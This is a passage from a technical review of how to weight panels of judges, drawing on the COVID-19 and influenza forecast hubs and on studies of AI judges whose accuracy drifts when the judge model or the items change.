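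Even good weights leave many errors that a panel could in principle avoid. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on 84.3% and the best model on 90.5%. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If two items get the same votes, fixed weights produce the same answer for both, even if the minority is right on one and wrong on the other.

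Every model was wrong on the remaining 1.6% of questions, so no choice among their answers could help. Correcting such errors requires a judge that has information the others lack. A judge from a different company, or one with a different prompt or output format, may not have it, but access to different evidence might provide it. For example, one judge could run the code it is grading or look up the law in question. A person could also check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts. At the error rate Kohli found on MNLI, checking 100 unanimous verdicts would reveal about nine mistakes.

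## A live forecasting system: weights updated from recent performance

A system in continuous use can revise its weights whenever another correct answer becomes known, whereas weights fitted once to a labelled set stay the same even if the judges change. Revising the weights protects the system against a judge that gets worse, but only once the judge's new errors outweigh its old record.

### Forgetting old results

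The simplest method is a rolling window, which counts only a judge's errors on recent items, such as the last 50. Discounting instead multiplies every old error by a number slightly below 1 each time a new outcome arrives, so older errors gradually count less.

Using a short window of recent items lets the weights adapt quickly but gives a poor estimate of each judge's reliability. If two judges have accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 and err independently, the less accurate judge will match or beat the other on about 29% of 20-item windows and about 6% of 100-item windows.

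### Exponential weights and their guarantee

The exponential weights method starts with equal weights. After each outcome, it multiplies each judge's weight by exp(−ηℓ), where ℓ is the judge's loss on that item, between 0 and 1, and η sets the speed of learning. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1. A judge's weight is therefore proportional to exp(−η × total loss so far). With η = 0.2, three judges with 2, 4 and 10 errors have weights of 0.53, 0.36 and 0.11.

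The method comes with a guarantee about its regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best single judge in hindsight. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, prove a general bound. For *d* judges, *T* items and the best choice of η, it implies that the regret of exponential weights is at most

√(*T* ln(*d*) / 2)

With five judges, this bound is about 28 over 1,000 items, or 0.028 per item, and it falls to 0.009 per item over 10,000 items. The guarantee holds for any sequence of losses, so the judges don't have to err independently or keep the same accuracy over time, but it doesn't ensure that the judges report honestly.

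However, the guarantee is relative to the best single judge, not the plain mean. If two judges are equally accurate and their errors are uncorrelated, the plain mean has half the error variance of either one. A method could therefore follow one judge throughout, satisfy the guarantee, and still have twice the squared error of the plain mean. In Qian and colleagues' terms, the guarantee covers combining for adaptation but not combining for improvement.

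### The lag after a good judge breaks

Suppose judge A gets the first 100 items right, while judge B gets every fifth item wrong. B has then made 20 more errors than A. An update now breaks A, which gets every later item wrong, while B makes no more mistakes. Exponential weights depend on each judge's total errors, so it takes 20 more items for B's weight to equal A's, whatever the value of η. If A had broken after 1,000 items, it would have taken 200.

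A partial failure takes longer to show. If A were wrong on half of the later items and B on a tenth, A's lead would shrink by 0.4 errors per item, and B would need about 50 items to catch up.

Fixed share, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1998, shortens the lag by returning some weight to judges that have fallen behind. After each exponential update, it takes a share α of all the weight and divides it equally:

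new weight = (1 − α) × (exponential weight) + α / *d*

This is the shrinkage formula, reapplied after every item. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) notes that α = 0 gives ordinary learned weights and α = 1 gives fixed weights. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) describes a slightly different version, in which each judge's share goes only to the other judges.

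The table applies four methods to the example of A and B, with η = 0.5.

| Method | B's weight when A breaks | Items until B catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights, full record | 0.005% | 20 |
| Rolling window of 50 items | 0.7% | 9 |
| Fixed share, α = 0.01 | 4.2% | 6 |
| Old errors discounted by 5% per item | 10% | 4 |

The methods that recover faster also give B more weight while A is still the better judge.

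Fixed share has its own guarantee, which compares it with a stronger benchmark, the best sequence of judges in hindsight with a limited number of changes between them. For five judges, 1,000 items and three changes, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' bound is about 128, compared with 28 for a single judge and no changes. The bound also assumes that the evaluator sets η and α to suit the number of changes, which nobody knows in advance.

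### The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub

From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from teams in universities, government and industry. The teams predicted reported deaths in each state one to four weeks ahead, and from July 2020 they also predicted cases. Every Monday the Hub combined the forecasts, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the combined forecasts in its official communications.

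In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) compared equal and learned weights while this system was running. This was difficult because some teams occasionally submitted absurd forecasts after software errors or faulty data, and some moved from among the best to among the worst within a few weeks.

Each forecast was a set of quantiles, values that the outcome should fall below with stated probabilities. The weighted interval score measures how far these lie from the outcome, and lower is better. Ray and colleagues divided each team's score by that of a baseline, which repeats the latest count and widens its uncertainty further ahead. If *r*<sub>m</sub> is team *m*'s relative score over the last 12 weeks, its weight is

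*w*<sub>m</sub> = exp(−θ*r*<sub>m</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(−θ*r*<sub>k</sub>)

The formula resembles exponential weights, but it uses an average over 12 weeks instead of a running total, so a long good record can't build up an ever larger lead. The number θ sets how strongly the weights favour the best teams. For three teams with relative scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0:

| θ | Score 0.6 | Score 0.8 | Score 1.0 |
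|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Each week, Ray and colleagues chose the θ that would have given the best combined forecasts over the preceding 12 weeks. They kept only the ten teams with the best records and took a weighted mean or weighted median of their quantiles. The weighted median is the value at which the forecasts' weights, added from the lowest forecast up, first reach half of the total. A team with more than half the weight largely determines the result, and the median no longer protects against that team's mistakes.

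### Learned weights in development and in live use

From late July 2020 to the end of April 2021, Ray and colleagues tried estimating weights from the past 4, 8 or 12 weeks or from the full history, and using separate weights for each forecast horizon or each quantile. None of these choices brought strong, consistent gains, and separate weights for each quantile made the scores worse. Fitting every team's weight directly did about as well at its best, but the results depended more on the settings.

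They fixed the methods for the live test on 3 May 2021 and did not change them before it ended on 14 March 2022. They calculated each date's weights only from the counts available then, since later corrections could change which teams seemed to have forecast well.

In the development period, learned weights beat equal weights for both cases and deaths. But just before the live test, the team cautiously reported that learned weights might be more accurate, particularly for deaths, while the equally weighted median was very competitive and little affected by outlying forecasts (*Challenges in training ensembles to forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths*, International Institute of Forecasters, 2021).

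In the live test, learned weights again improved the forecasts of deaths, and the weighted median beat the equally weighted one in nearly every week. Learned weights made the forecasts of cases worse. The weighted median's average score, where higher is worse, was about 2,390 above the equally weighted median's, and the weighted mean's was about 2,000 above. Like the forecasts, these scores are measured in weekly cases in a state. A researcher who had ended the study in April 2021 would have recommended learned weights for both deaths and cases.

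Ray and colleagues attribute the split to how the best teams made their forecasts. Cases rise and fall before deaths do, so a good model of deaths can use recent cases to anticipate when deaths will start to rise or fall. Cases have no equally reliable early signal, and the teams with the best recent records were often just extending the current trend, which works well until the trend changes. In forecasts made the week before a local peak in cases, learned weights were more accurate for the peak week itself but had much larger errors for the weeks after it.

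### How a team gained weight just before it failed

For many months, the learned weights for cases relied on a team called LNQ-ens1 and performed well. After LNQ-ens1 stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, much of its weight passed to another team, Karlen-pypm, whose case forecasts were less stable.

In July 2021, Karlen-pypm was the only team to predict the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave. It had by far the best score, so its learned weight increased. But it kept predicting growth as the wave began to subside, and within a few weeks it had the worst score of all. Much the same happened with JHUAPL-Bucky in the Omicron wave of January 2022. It was one of the few models that captured the initial rise, and it gained weight and then overshot near the peak.

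The delay was partly unavoidable. Nobody can score a four-week forecast until four weeks later, and good new scores then have to outweigh older ones in the 12-week window. Teams that predicted the rise therefore gained weight only when it was nearly over.

Ray and colleagues calculated which weights would have worked best each week, once the outcomes were known. These weights favoured the same two teams early in each wave and dropped them before the peak. The best weights for one week were only weakly related to those for the next, so even an accurate measurement of recent performance was a poor guide to future performance.

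The failures around Delta and Omicron came mainly from nonstationarity, a change over time in which teams were reliable, rather than from the estimation error that explains many narrow wins for simple averages in economic archives. Twelve weeks of forecasts for 50 states and four horizons give up to 2,400 scores per team. Epidemics in different states often moved together, so these scores contain less information than the same number of independent scores would. But the method estimated only one parameter, θ, beyond the teams' records, and data from more states would not have prevented the failures.

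### Limits on the largest weight

In January 2022, Ray and colleagues tested caps on the weight of any one team. They enforced each cap by allowing only values of θ that kept the largest weight below it. This also made the other weights more equal, instead of just cutting the largest one.

A cap of 0.1 on each team's weight gives ten teams equal weights, and it did not help for deaths or cases. For deaths, caps of 0.3 or more made little difference because the learned weights had rarely exceeded 0.3. For cases, caps greatly improved the average score, mostly near the peaks of waves, and the best caps were around 0.2 to 0.3.

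This is weaker evidence than the live test, because Ray and colleagues chose the caps after seeing the failures the caps were meant to prevent. The mechanism is still plausible. With a cap of 0.3, it takes at least two teams on the same side to control a weighted median, so one team that overshoots cannot control the forecast alone.

The Hub changed its official method gradually, according to Ray and colleagues and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's own record.

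| From | Official combination |
|---|---|
| April 2020 | Equally weighted mean |
| Late July 2020 | Equally weighted median |
| Mid-November 2021 | Weighted median of the ten best teams for deaths |
| January 2022 | The same for deaths, with no weight above 0.3 |

The Hub kept the equally weighted median for cases and hospital admissions in November 2021, as *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025) notes. It had limited its official case forecasts to one week ahead in September 2021.

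### Replications in Europe

Ray and colleagues ran the same methods over the same months on the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which covered 32 countries. Learned weights did worse than the equally weighted median for deaths as well as cases. Missing forecasts are one likely reason, since about half of the European teams covered only a few countries. When one of the ten chosen teams had no forecast for a country, the method gave it no weight there and scaled up the other teams' weights, so in many countries only a few teams remained.

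Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, tested a milder rule on the same hub. They made each team's weight inversely proportional to its relative score. The table gives errors relative to the baseline forecast, so lower is better.

| Forecast | Mean, equal | Mean, weighted | Median, equal | Median, weighted |
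|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, 1 week ahead | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Cases, 4 weeks ahead | 1.12 | 1.07 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Deaths, 1 week ahead | 1.81 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Deaths, 4 weeks ahead | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

For deaths one week ahead, weighting kept a few extreme forecasts from distorting the mean, but the equally weighted median did slightly better. Comparing learned weights only with the equally weighted mean would have made the weights look far more useful than they were.

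Smaller studies also found little benefit. In *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, which covers early 2021, weights based on recent scores fluctuated widely and brought no clear gain. *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts* (Amaral, Wolffram and colleagues, 2025) combined estimates of current hospital admissions in Germany. Weights inversely proportional to past scores did very slightly better than equal weights, while weights optimised on recent data did worse.

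Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, reused the European data from the five countries with the most forecasts. Each week they selected the 3, 5, 8 or 10 models that had performed best over the previous four weeks, and combined them with equal or score-based weights. Neither the selection nor the weights consistently improved on the median of all models. Some small groups of models did beat the full set, but Becker and colleagues found no reliable way to identify them in advance. They recommend an unweighted median of about four to six models. They also caution that their data included no near-identical models and none that were clearly poor throughout, the two cases where weights or selection would help most.

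### Influenza, with longer records and shorter ones

Learned weights succeeded in an earlier live test on influenza, where they were based on a much longer record. Reich, McGowan and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza*, fitted weights for 21 models on seven past seasons and fixed them before the 2017/18 season began. Although that season was unusually severe, the weighted combination beat the CDC's simple average, scoring 0.337 against 0.321. The score is roughly the average probability given to values close to the outcome. The CDC adopted the method for the following season.

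The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the simple average covered 28 models, most of which were not in the weighted combination. But the result suggests that seven seasons of data can reveal lasting differences between models that 12 weeks cannot. The models' relative performance varied a lot from season to season, and weights based only on the latest season would have followed that variation.

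The CDC's influenza hub later switched to predicting hospital admissions, and the set of submitted models changed each year. So in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) had to learn the weights afresh each season. They used the COVID-19 Hub's formula, a cap of 0.3, and windows of 2, 4 or 6 weeks. The table shows each version's error divided by that of the equally weighted median, so a figure below 1 means the learned weights had the lower error.

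| Learned version | US, 2022–23 | US, 2023–24 | US, 2024–25 | States, 2022–23 | States, 2023–24 | States, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
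| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.04 |

Learned weights won 23 of the 36 comparisons, but no version won all six of its comparisons. The two-week mean won five but more than doubled the error in the sixth. The six-week median won in both of the first two seasons, nationally and by state, but lost in the third, when admissions had several peaks. Choosing a weighting method by its past record can therefore fail, as can choosing a forecaster that way.

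The CDC was still using the equally weighted median operationally, and Frutos and colleagues conclude that it may remain preferable until one learned version performs best more consistently. The median is a safe choice but not always the most accurate. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that the hub's combined forecast ranked second among all models in the first season and fifth in the second.

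### What carries over to AI judges

An epidemic hub can check every forecast against the outcome within weeks, at no extra cost. But a panel of AI judges can usually be scored only on items that someone pays a person to label, so the lag in the example of A and B is measured in labelled items. If people label 2% of what the panel judges, 20 labelled items correspond to 1,000 verdicts, most of them given while the broken judge still has the most weight.

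Scarce labels also weaken the regret guarantees. *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (2026) uses exponential-style updates to weight two sources of ratings with a limited number of human labels. Its regret bound grows with *T*<sup>2/3</sup>, compared with √*T* when every item has a label. For 10,000 items, that is about 460 compared with 100, ignoring constants. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) studies the related problem of choosing which language model should answer each prompt. The main part of its bound grows roughly with *T*/√*m*, where *m* is the number of prompts with feedback, so that part is about ten times as large when 1% of prompts have feedback as when all of them do.

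When an AI judge is updated, the evaluator can build it a new performance record in a day by rerunning it on an old labelled set, provided the judge has not seen the labels in training. This helps less when the items being judged change, because the old set no longer resembles them.

A panel of judges faces the same problem as in the Delta episode whenever items of one kind arrive together. Suppose a panel grades mostly coding tasks for a month and one judge excels at them. That judge's weight peaks at the end of the month, just as essays start to arrive. Ray and colleagues think the most promising remedy for forecasters with long records is to let the weights depend on conditions, such as whether cases are rising. A panel of judges could do the same by keeping a separate record for each kind of task, but it would need enough labels for each kind.

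A panel also needs a rule for missing judges. LNQ-ens1's departure is like a developer retiring a model, and the gaps in the European data are like refusals and time-outs. In both cases, rescaling the remaining weights can give most of the influence to a judge whose past performance justified far less. An evaluator who caps the weights should therefore apply the cap after rescaling.

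## Tests of AI judges when the models or the tasks change

A learned weight stays useful only while the judges' errors keep roughly the same pattern. That pattern can change even if the judge stays the same. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to mean a drop in a fixed judge's agreement with people because the items it receives have changed.

Most available tests cover a single judge, or a formula that corrects one judge's scores, not the weights of a panel. They show whether the error rates that the weights depend on stay constant, but not how much accuracy a panel loses when those rates change.

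### How an outdated weight does harm

Suppose judges A and B score essays with uncorrelated errors, and their error variances are 1 and 4. The best weights are then 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Now suppose the panel scores legal answers instead, and B is as reliable as before but A is less reliable. The table gives the panel's error variance with the old weights, equal weights, and weights halfway between the two.

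| A's error variance on the new items | Best weight for A | Old weights (0.8, 0.2) | Halfway (0.65, 0.35) | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1.25 |
| 2.15 | 0.65 | 1.54 | 1.40 | 1.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.72 | 2.18 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 5.28 | 3.87 | 3.00 |

The old weights become worse than equal ones once A's error variance exceeds about 2.15, although A is still the better judge at that point. The two sets of weights do equally well when the best weight for A is 0.65, halfway between 0.5 and 0.8. The best weights depend on how reliable the judges are relative to one another, so they would still be 0.8 and 0.2 if both judges' error variances had doubled.

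### Which changes affect a judge's error rates

| Change | Must the judge's error rates change? | Must its best weight change? |
|---|---|---|
| Different mix of good and bad items | No, if the evaluator measures them separately on good and bad items | No, but the panel's pass mark should move |
| New kinds of item | No, but they often do | Only if the judges' relative reliability changes |
| New generation of systems being judged | No, but they often do | Only if the judges' relative reliability changes |
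| Silent or announced update of the judge | No, but they can move in either direction | Nobody knows until someone tests the new version |

A different mix of good and bad items is the mildest of these changes, but it can still mislead an evaluator who records only overall accuracy. Suppose judge A passes 95% of good items and fails 60% of bad ones, while judge B passes 70% of good items and fails 90% of bad ones. If 80% of items are good, A's accuracy is 88% and B's is 74%. If 20% are good, A's is 67% and B's is 86%. The log-odds weights would change from 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B to 0.7 and 1.8, though neither judge has changed. If the evaluator records separate rates for good and bad items, as with rare failures, those rates stay the same and only the starting odds that an item is good have to change.

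Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same fact to correct the share of answers that a judge passes. Sensitivity is the share of good items that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad items that it fails. The corrected share is

(share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the main simulation by Lee and colleagues, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If half of all answers are good, it passes 60% of them, and the formula gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), which is the correct 50%. This result doesn't depend on the share of good answers in the labelled set. A common alternative subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled set. If only 25% of the labelled answers were good, the judge passed 45% of them, so this method subtracts 20 points from 60% and gives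 40%. Lee and colleagues found that three rival corrections became biased when the share of good answers changed, while theirs did not.

The guarantee holds only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and harder items can change both. In *JURIST* (2026), which trains small judges to choose between pieces of code, hard problems made up 46.6% of the test set but accounted for 86.5% of one judge's errors. The judge was wrong on 31.5% of the hard problems, which implies it was wrong on about 4% of the others. At these rates, it would be wrong about 11% of the time, instead of 17%, on a set with 23% hard problems, like the one used for training.

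### Carrying a correction from one domain to another

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) reports the largest test on new kinds of items. Thirteen judges, mostly small open models, estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The answers came from two small models and covered eight domains, including mathematics, code, summaries and multiple-choice questions, with 40 items in each. Afrin and Shihab fitted a correction on 24 items from one domain and tested it on 24 items from another, for a total of 1,176 transfers.

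The tests used several kinds of correction. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the judge's probability by one number, which usually makes an overconfident judge's probabilities less extreme. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another. For the eight judges that scored both models' answers, the table shows how often a correction gave the probabilities a higher squared error than the judge's raw ones.

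| Correction | Fitted on | Harmful, first model's answers | Harmful, second model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | one other domain | 13% | 8% |
| Temperature | all other domains | 17% | 9% |
| Platt | one other domain | 34% | 24% |
| Temperature | 16 labels from the new domain | 9% | 5% |
| Platt | 16 labels from the new domain | 12% | 11% |

The accuracy gap between two domains, meaning the difference in the share of answers that are correct, was a weak predictor of harmful transfers. Its correlation with the change in error under Platt scaling was 0.25 on the first model's answers (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55) and only 0.09 on the second's. Using the same labels to measure both the gap and the harm would have made the correlation look much stronger, at 0.44.

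The gap can't show whether a judge's probabilities are still accurate in a new domain. Suppose a judge gives half of the answers a 25% probability of being correct and the other half 75%, and these probabilities are accurate in the old domain. In one new domain they are still accurate. In another, 75% of the low-rated answers and 25% of the high-rated ones are correct, so each probability is off by 50 percentage points. The gap is zero in both new domains because half of all answers are correct in all three domains.

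Afrin and Shihab also turned the gap into a formal test that rejects a correction only when its error in the new domain must exceed a set tolerance. To allow for chance, the test subtracts a margin from the observed gap. With 16 labels per domain the margin is about 2.7, but a gap between two shares can't exceed 1, so the test can't reject any correction. With 1,024 labels the margin is still about 0.33, and the test caught only 13% of the harmful corrections in simulations. Passing such a test is therefore no evidence that a correction is safe. Sixteen labels were far more useful for fitting a new correction than for checking the old one.

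Stronger judges gained less from corrections fitted on another domain. Platt scaling fitted this way did harm in 55% of transfers for four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, probably because their raw probabilities were already better. It also made Claude Sonnet 4.5 worse on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new domain never did.

The results are only indirect evidence about panel weights, because new weights can change a panel's ranking of answers, while a correction that preserves the order of one judge's scores cannot change that judge's ranking. Still, the one-parameter correction did harm much less often than the two-parameter one. This is the closest evidence that an evaluator who must reuse weights in a new domain should keep them simple and close to equal.

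### One labelled set for several judged models

Labels are expensive, so an evaluator would like to measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for every other model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can distort a comparison. The key quantity is

*J* = sensitivity + specificity − 1

which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. If the judge has the same error rates on both models, the true difference between them is the difference in the shares the judge passes, divided by *J*.

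Suppose model A is right 70% of the time and model B 75%, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal. If *J* is 0.3 on both models' answers, the judge passes 56% of A's and 57.5% of B's, and dividing the 1.5-point difference by 0.3 gives the true difference of 5 points. But if *J* is 0.4 on B's answers, the judge passes 60% of them, and the same correction gives 13 points. If *J* is 0.6 on B's answers, the corrected difference is 30 points, while the uncorrected one is 9. In simulations with a true difference of 5 points and *J* = 0.3 for one model, Fiedler likewise found that the shared correction became worse than no correction by the time *J* differed by 0.3 between the models.

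The error can also reverse the result. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, where Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. One judge, Mistral Large, passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, so it scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Dividing by Qwen's *J* of 0.38 widened this gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). A second judge made the same mistake, with a corrected gap of 22 points in Qwen's favour.

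Using separate labels for each model removed the false confidence, but the same formula then gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, because the judge was hardly better than guessing on Gemma's answers. PPI++, which relies more on the labelled answers, correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of the lead, about 14 points, was too high.

Reusing a correction can still be unsafe when tests find no clear difference in *J*. On mathematics questions, the 95% intervals for the difference in *J* included zero for both judges. The models were practically tied, but the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind under one judge and 6 under the other, and the intervals for both gaps excluded zero.

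These results don't contradict those of Lee and colleagues, whose correction still works when the number of good answers changes. Fiedler instead changed how the judge treats good and bad answers from different models. A judge might treat them differently for several reasons, including a preference for its own model family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four open model families each favoured answers from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. A weight learned on one company's outputs may therefore not suit another's.

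Newer systems can also make mistakes that are harder to spot. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) used three training methods on each of three models to make nine judges, all trained on mathematics answers from older, weaker systems. All nine were less accurate on answers from newer, stronger systems. Judges trained on the newer answers lost less accuracy when tested on the older ones. The nine judges had learned directly from the older answers, so judges that only follow a prompt may lose accuracy more slowly as systems improve.

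A small sample from each judged system can show whether it is reasonable to reuse a correction fitted on another system. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) fitted a correction on one system and checked its average error on four others. It carried over to three, but overrated the fourth, which was deliberately unhelpful, by 0.31. The reference scores came from GPT-5, so the check measures agreement with a stronger model, not with people.

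### What happens when the judge is replaced

A newer or larger model is not reliably a better judge. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax-M2 on four datasets. Of the 18 upgrades they tested, only the one from Qwen3's 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a statistically clear gain, and only on two datasets. On one dataset, PandaLM, the largest Qwen3 scored slightly below the smallest (76.9% against 77.9%).

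The best judge also depended on the dataset. GLM-5.1 led on LLMBar, MiniMax-M2.7 on PandaLM and mimo-v2-pro on Chatbot Arena. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a new model should get the same weight as the one it replaces, or a higher one.

Asking the same judge several times helped little. In the jury experiment, Yang and colleagues weighted votes from repeated runs of one model equally. Qwen3-1.7B scored 46.3% on LLMBar with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The correlation between votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 juries, so by the Kish formula five votes carried little more information than one. The correlation was lower for MiniMax, at 0.66 to 0.71, but five votes were still equivalent to only about 1.3 to 1.4 independent votes. Juries of different models also did worse than independent voters would have. Yang and colleagues did not test learned weights.

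Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. The table shows how far each update shifted the average score, in standard deviations, and how much of the top 30% changed. Some proposals move in and out of the top 30% even when the same version scores them twice, so the last column gives only the turnover beyond that.

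| Update | Shift in average score | Top 30% replaced | Beyond normal variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Gemma's average shifted the least, but Gemma had by far the most additional turnover. The new Gemma was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, and these changes largely cancelled out in the average. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score but wrote a different explanation for each.

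If a judge's scores all shift by a constant amount, the evaluator can subtract the shift and keep the old weight. If the judge orders items differently, the evaluator should re-estimate its weight. A judge that gives nearly every item the same score should be dropped from the panel for that task, though perhaps not for others, since the new Mistral still distinguished good code from bad.

Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls on a fixed set of proposals before a new model version scores anything that matters. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the test measured a shift of 0.45 standard deviations towards strictness. The shift on the wider pool was 0.73, so the test got the direction right but understated the size.

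Evaluators don't know when a silent update will happen, so they need to check the judge continuously. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), the current judge regularly re-scores a fixed set of items with human labels. The items and labels stay the same, so a lasting change in the gap between the labels and the judge's scores must come from the judge. The method works like a series of bets that the gap has changed. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance that a stake of 1 ever grows to 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check the running total after every item without increasing the chance of a false alarm.

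A test using a fixed set of items detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. The usual method, which repeats an ordinary significance test after every new observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. An evaluator who re-estimated the weights after each false alarm would repeatedly discard good records. The fixed items can't reveal a change in the tasks, so detecting one requires fresh labels.

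### A judge tuned on 15 items

A judge can also appear to get worse because its original record overstated its accuracy. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a judge that rated software quality on a five-point scale. The developers adjusted its prompt on 15 code directories until it gave exactly the same score as senior engineers on 80% of them. On the full set of 54 directories, the same prompt matched the reference scores on 51.9%.

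If the 15 are part of the 54 and their scores did not change, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Some of this drop may come from the labels, because people scored only the original 15, and a model tuned to match their scores labeled the other 39. The original sample was also so small that, even without any tuning, 12 matches out of 15 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to 96%. An evaluator who sets a judge's weight using the same items used to write its prompt will therefore tend to trust it too much.

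### Judges without a record

As Fiedler notes, an evaluator can give a newly released judge a record by running it on the stored labelled items. If no suitable labels exist, the evaluator has to choose a starting weight. Lee and colleagues smooth their estimated error rates by adding one success and one failure to each count, much as *Calibrate, Don't Curate* does for weights, so a judge without labels has no say. The evaluator could instead shrink the estimate towards the average accuracy *a* of the other judges:

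(number right + *ka*) / (number of labels + *k*)

Here *k* is the number of labels the starting guess counts as. With *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 20, a new judge starts at an accuracy of 0.8 and a weight of 1.39. If it then gets 5 of its first 10 items right, its estimated accuracy falls to 0.70 and its weight to 0.85. After 50 right out of 100, its estimated accuracy is 0.55 and its weight is 0.20. Starting a new judge this way is reasonable if it resembles the others, but the Mistral update shows why a short test should come first.

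Attempts to estimate a new model's reliability as a judge without any labels have had mixed results. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) trained a correction on the internal activity of 49 judges and applied it to a judge that was not among them. That judge's agreement with people rose by 7.7 percentage points on LLMBar but fell by 0.7 and 3.1 points on two other benchmarks. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give.

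### Re-estimating weights and watching for disagreement

The most direct remedy is to collect new labels under the new conditions. *JudgeProfile* (2026) left 21 judges unchanged and used labels from each of 17 datasets to refit only how much weight each judge's overall verdict gave to 87 attributes of an answer. Average accuracy rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. These weights apply within a single judge, not across a panel, but the result shows that refitting can help even when the model stays the same.

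AI judges in production need a regular supply of new human labels. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which people check about 300 explanations a week, with extra attention to new catalogue items. Signs of drift lead to a revised rubric, which a person must approve, and the developers keep the old one so they can revert to it. A random sample of 300 has about an 80% chance of revealing that a judge's accuracy has fallen from 80% to 73%. Smaller changes take several weeks to detect, and rolling or discounted weights reflect them with the same delay.

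Disagreement within the panel can give an earlier warning, because it needs no labels. Suppose three judges err independently and are each right 80% of the time. Every pair then agrees on 68% of items. If one judge's accuracy drops to 60%, it will agree with each of the others on only 56%, while those two still agree on 68%. A few hundred items are enough to detect this difference. If all three drop to 70%, perhaps because the items have become harder, every pair's agreement falls to 58%.

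A change in agreement between judges doesn't show which of them is right. If an update corrects a mistake that one judge shared with the others, that judge will start to disagree with them, and lowering its weight would be the wrong response. If all the judges begin to make the same new mistake, their agreement may rise. When agreement changes, an evaluator should therefore get labels for some of the disputed items and a few of the unanimous ones, and move the weights towards equal until those labels arrive.

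## Theory and experiments on gaming the weights

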